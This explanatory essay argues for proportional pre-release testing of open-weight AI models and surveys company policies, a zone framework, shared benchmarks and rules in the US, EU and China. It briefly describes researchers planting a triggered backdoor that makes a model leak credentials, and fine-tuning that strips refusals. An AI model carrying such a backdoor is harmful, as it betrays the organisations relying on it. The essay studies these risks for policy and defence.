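A few weeks of testing is a small burden on users, yet most developers of open-weight models don't appear to run the tests that matter most. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for evaluating such models and reviews releases from the start of 2025 to April 2026 against them. Only one of the 37 model families met all four, and most met none. Paskov and colleagues argue that existing tests, largely designed for closed models, don't account for what changes when anyone can alter the weights.

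The count of model families doesn't show how dangerous each one is, and it may miss tests whose results companies didn't publish. The review also stops before July, when Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling after a fine-tuning study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes tests under malicious fine-tuning as uncommon, but it only partly confirms the result of Paskov and colleagues because it cites them as part of its evidence.

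### What companies have promised

Under a frontier safety policy, a company names the abilities it considers dangerous, tests its models for them, and commits to precautions if a model has those abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. They included Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, which all publish open weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list, though any of them may have published a policy in the year since.

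The twelve policies differ on points that matter for open weights. Nine give conditions for halting a planned deployment, and seven commit the company to tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities. Meta's and Amazon's policies do both, while Nvidia's does neither.

A company's policy is also hard to rely on without evidence that the company followed it. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework, though the framework didn't commit Meta to publish one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Llama 4 Maverick as a frontier model whose weights Meta released without tamper-resistant safeguards. Meta may have tested the model thoroughly, but outsiders had no good way to tell.

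According to Özcan and colleagues, by mid-2025 Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type but no further capability testing. Such moderation usually doesn't apply to people who download the model.

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published some relevant evidence that September, in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. Tse and colleagues cite the paper to show that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is still easy to manipulate, and that later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. A warning published eight months after the weights can help defenders and the developers of later models, but it can't affect the decision to release R1.

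Moonshot has reported how much hacking ability it removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro, while British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of the earlier Kimi K3. Neither Moonshot's figures for this one safeguard nor the institutes' tests replace a worst-case study like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

### A framework written for open weights

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is unusual because a developer of frontier open-weight models helped write it. It says that developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. It also asks them to judge each release on four dimensions:

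- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, from a criminal to a careless operator.
- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced person could get the model to do after altering it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society could withstand the harm and recover.

A release is too dangerous when its environment, threats and capability together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should be considered dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Suppose a closed service becomes too risky once its model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. If fine-tuning typically adds 15 percentage points, an attacker could fine-tune an open model that completes 45% on release to reach 60%. The limit for the open model should then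 be 45% or lower, since its developer also can't rely on filters and account checks.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies with the safeguards removed | Publishes the weights with documentation, and follows their effects through whatever feedback it can get |
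| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions by the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, restricts access to vetted users, or offers a hosted service while it considers publishing the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Refusals in the shipped version aren't enough to put a model in the green zone. Tse and colleagues want components retested after any material change to the training data, the tools a model can use or how people access it. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only defences outside the model remain.

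The framework is less precise about where the zones begin. It takes its red lines from a companion document by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, but doesn't specify how much lower the limits for open weights should be. Developers are supposed to judge the four dimensions as a whole, which allows for differences between models but also makes it easier for a company to find its own model acceptable.

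Societal resilience is also hard to apply. A model that is too dangerous today may be acceptable once software companies and hospitals have better defences. But published weights reach every country at once, so a limit suited to the best-defended country would be too high for the others.

Nobody has to follow the framework, and Z.ai has a commercial interest in rules it can meet. The framework is useful mainly because it gives outsiders something specific to ask for. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in stages, came out three months before the framework without published safety results. For its next frontier model, Z.ai could publish the worst-case tests and say which zone the model falls in and why.

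### Tests that many companies can share

A small developer may not be able to afford its own tests. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench, a free suite it developed with Microsoft and other companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that it combines shared definitions of risk, tests, and further training meant to fix the weaknesses the tests find. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built the definitions into a public safety index. The index includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

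The suite should make basic testing cheaper and results easier to compare, but it was designed mostly for companies that use AI models. Its definitions come from guidance that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* explains that they cover 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. A good score would reassure a bank that wants to run a model for its customers, but it would be much weaker evidence about what a hostile laboratory could do with the same weights after retraining them.

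### The United States: a voluntary review and unfinished bills

President Trump issued an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026. The order directs federal agencies to counter cybersecurity threats from AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). In the order, the government also asks for early access to AI models so that it can oversee them, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

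The US review of frontier models seems to exclude open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the administration's voluntary guidelines exempt American companies' open-weight models. The Straits Times reported in August that Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt. If both reports are right, the review leaves out nearly all the most capable open-weight models. The White House had no plans to publish the guidelines at the time, so outsiders couldn't easily check either report.

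A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for comment on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a safety plan, and independent auditors would check every six months whether they were following it. Before releasing a model, a company would have to disclose which risks it had assessed, what it found and what it did in response. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

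These duties would have given outsiders much of the evidence that companies now leave out, but they wouldn't have set a score that every model had to meet. The bill also focuses on catastrophes, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage to property. This focus suits the concern about biological weapons. The attacks on 19 organisations with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 would probably fall far below the threshold, although many such attacks together could do great harm.

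The other bill, Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would encourage people to use American open models. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* reports that Congress advanced it on 1 September. The bill would require regular public announcements about the risks of using models from foreign adversaries, which would presumably lead the government to examine those models. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calls this a double standard. It has an obvious interest in defending Chinese models, but the criticism is fair when it comes to misuse, because a dangerous model gives an attacker the same abilities whoever published it.

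The future of both bills is uncertain. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear at the start of December what Congress would do about AI. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

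California's existing law, Senate Bill 53, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text quoted by METR. The framework must explain how the company sets and checks thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company therefore chooses its own thresholds but must follow them once they are published. This improves on a voluntary policy, but a company that sets a high threshold can still lawfully publish a dangerous model. The Great American AI Act would suspend for three years state laws on how companies build AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them.

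### The European Union: binding duties for the most capable models

The European Union has gone furthest towards compulsory testing. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026, *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*). The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk. According to Tse and colleagues, the Act's code of practice still requires providers of those models to evaluate them, test them against adversaries, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

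As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per training token. Kimi K3 uses about 103 billion parameters per token, so it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. A frontier model of that size could easily have had that much training, but a small model trained on a larger model's answers might stay below the threshold and still be dangerous.

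The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. Özcan and colleagues add that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning users.

The code also covers changes made after release. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the new version. This makes sense for a company that retrains an open model and sells it, but it will do little about an anonymous person who strips a model's refusals and uploads the result.

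The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a provider and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To keep a dangerous model closed, the Commission would need the test results early enough to issue an order before publication, because a later order could only stop official distribution. Orders may also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with little business in Europe.

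### China: rules on content, advice on open models

China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gave more specific advice in the third version of its AI safety framework, issued in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on rules, tell users about a model's risks, and name prohibited uses. These are recommendations, and a list of prohibited uses is weak protection. Meta's licence banned military use of its models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used them.

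The export controls that China's Commerce Ministry proposed in October could restrict open release more directly. But limits on which AI abilities can be exported wouldn't necessarily require developers to test for biological risks, or protect people in China from a model released there.

### Reasons for exempting open models

Supporters of an exemption worry that testing would help Chinese companies overtake American ones. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. But a short test would not change any of the reasons the institute gives for the Chinese lead. American companies release open models irregularly, so customers can't plan around them, and leading developers keep even older models closed partly because they fear that rivals will copy them.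 American licences are also stricter. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese ones have one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

Another reason is that outsiders can examine an open model. Tse and colleagues cite researchers who argue that this reveals flaws sooner and makes evaluations more credible. This is a good argument for openness, but testing a model after publication is too late to keep the weights from people who would misuse them. Outsiders also can't examine everything. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that fine-tuning thousands of models to test them would take a great deal of computing. Testing the original model once takes much less computing than testing every altered copy.

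Organisations that run a model can also take on some of the responsibility for testing it. Microsoft and Nvidia advise them to confirm that their copy matches the one the developer published before they test its behaviour, since someone may have tampered with it. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers hid a flaw in an Alibaba model that made it hand over project credentials when its input contained a trigger. A hospital has good reason to look for such flaws, so testing by users can prevent accidents. The developer still has to test for misuse, because criminals have no reason to check a model for it.

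A more difficult objection is that tests can't prove a model safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, after extensive tests, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The limits of testing are a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but they are not a reason to exempt open models, because a danger that the tests missed is harder to correct once the weights are public.

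### Tiered testing or a safe harbour

Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. More capable models would have to meet stricter conditions, and developers could choose from a range of options between publishing the weights and keeping them closed. If Krueger is right, though, nobody can fully demonstrate that a model is safe. A workable rule would require less, such as evidence that a worst-case version adds little to the risk from existing models and that the total risk is still acceptable.

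A tiered rule also needs a cheap way to decide which models to test thoroughly. The Great American AI Act uses the developer's revenue, and the European Union uses the amount of computing used in training. Both are easy to check, but a small company can build a dangerous model, and a model trained with little computing may be more capable than expected because it learned from a better one. Ability is the better measure, but measuring it requires testing. A developer could start with a few inexpensive tests of hacking and biology, and do a full worst-case study only if the model roughly matched or beat the best open models.

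The rule would also have to specify what kind of attacker the test represents. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends settling this before testing begins, so that a developer can't choose the attacker to suit the results. It describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model might pass a test based on a lone novice with a week and still be very useful to a trained team with a year.

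The Manhattan Institute proposes an exchange instead of a general duty. The leading American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. Under the institute's proposed safe harbour, a company that accepted this protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once they passed independent risk evaluations.

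This would give companies a reason to submit to outside testing, and it could produce more tested open models than a rule that only restricts releases. But it would cover only companies that want the antitrust exemption. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai would have no reason to join, and neither would an American start-up that would gain nothing from the exemption. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to pass models, because failing one would delay a promised release. The agreement could reduce this pressure by letting a company publish an older or less capable model when the planned one fails.

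A safe harbour also depends on how strong competing models are. The Manhattan Institute wants the released models to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, and admits that the range between these limits may be narrow. If Chinese open models become dangerous, there may be no model that meets both conditions, and a company would have to choose between a weak release and an unsafe one.

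The two proposals could work together. The tiered rule would set the minimum for every capable model, and the safe harbour would reward companies that publish models meeting it. The tiered rule matters more because it could cover the developers most likely to publish without testing. In the United States it would need a law, and it would have to include the open-weight models that the current review reportedly leaves out.
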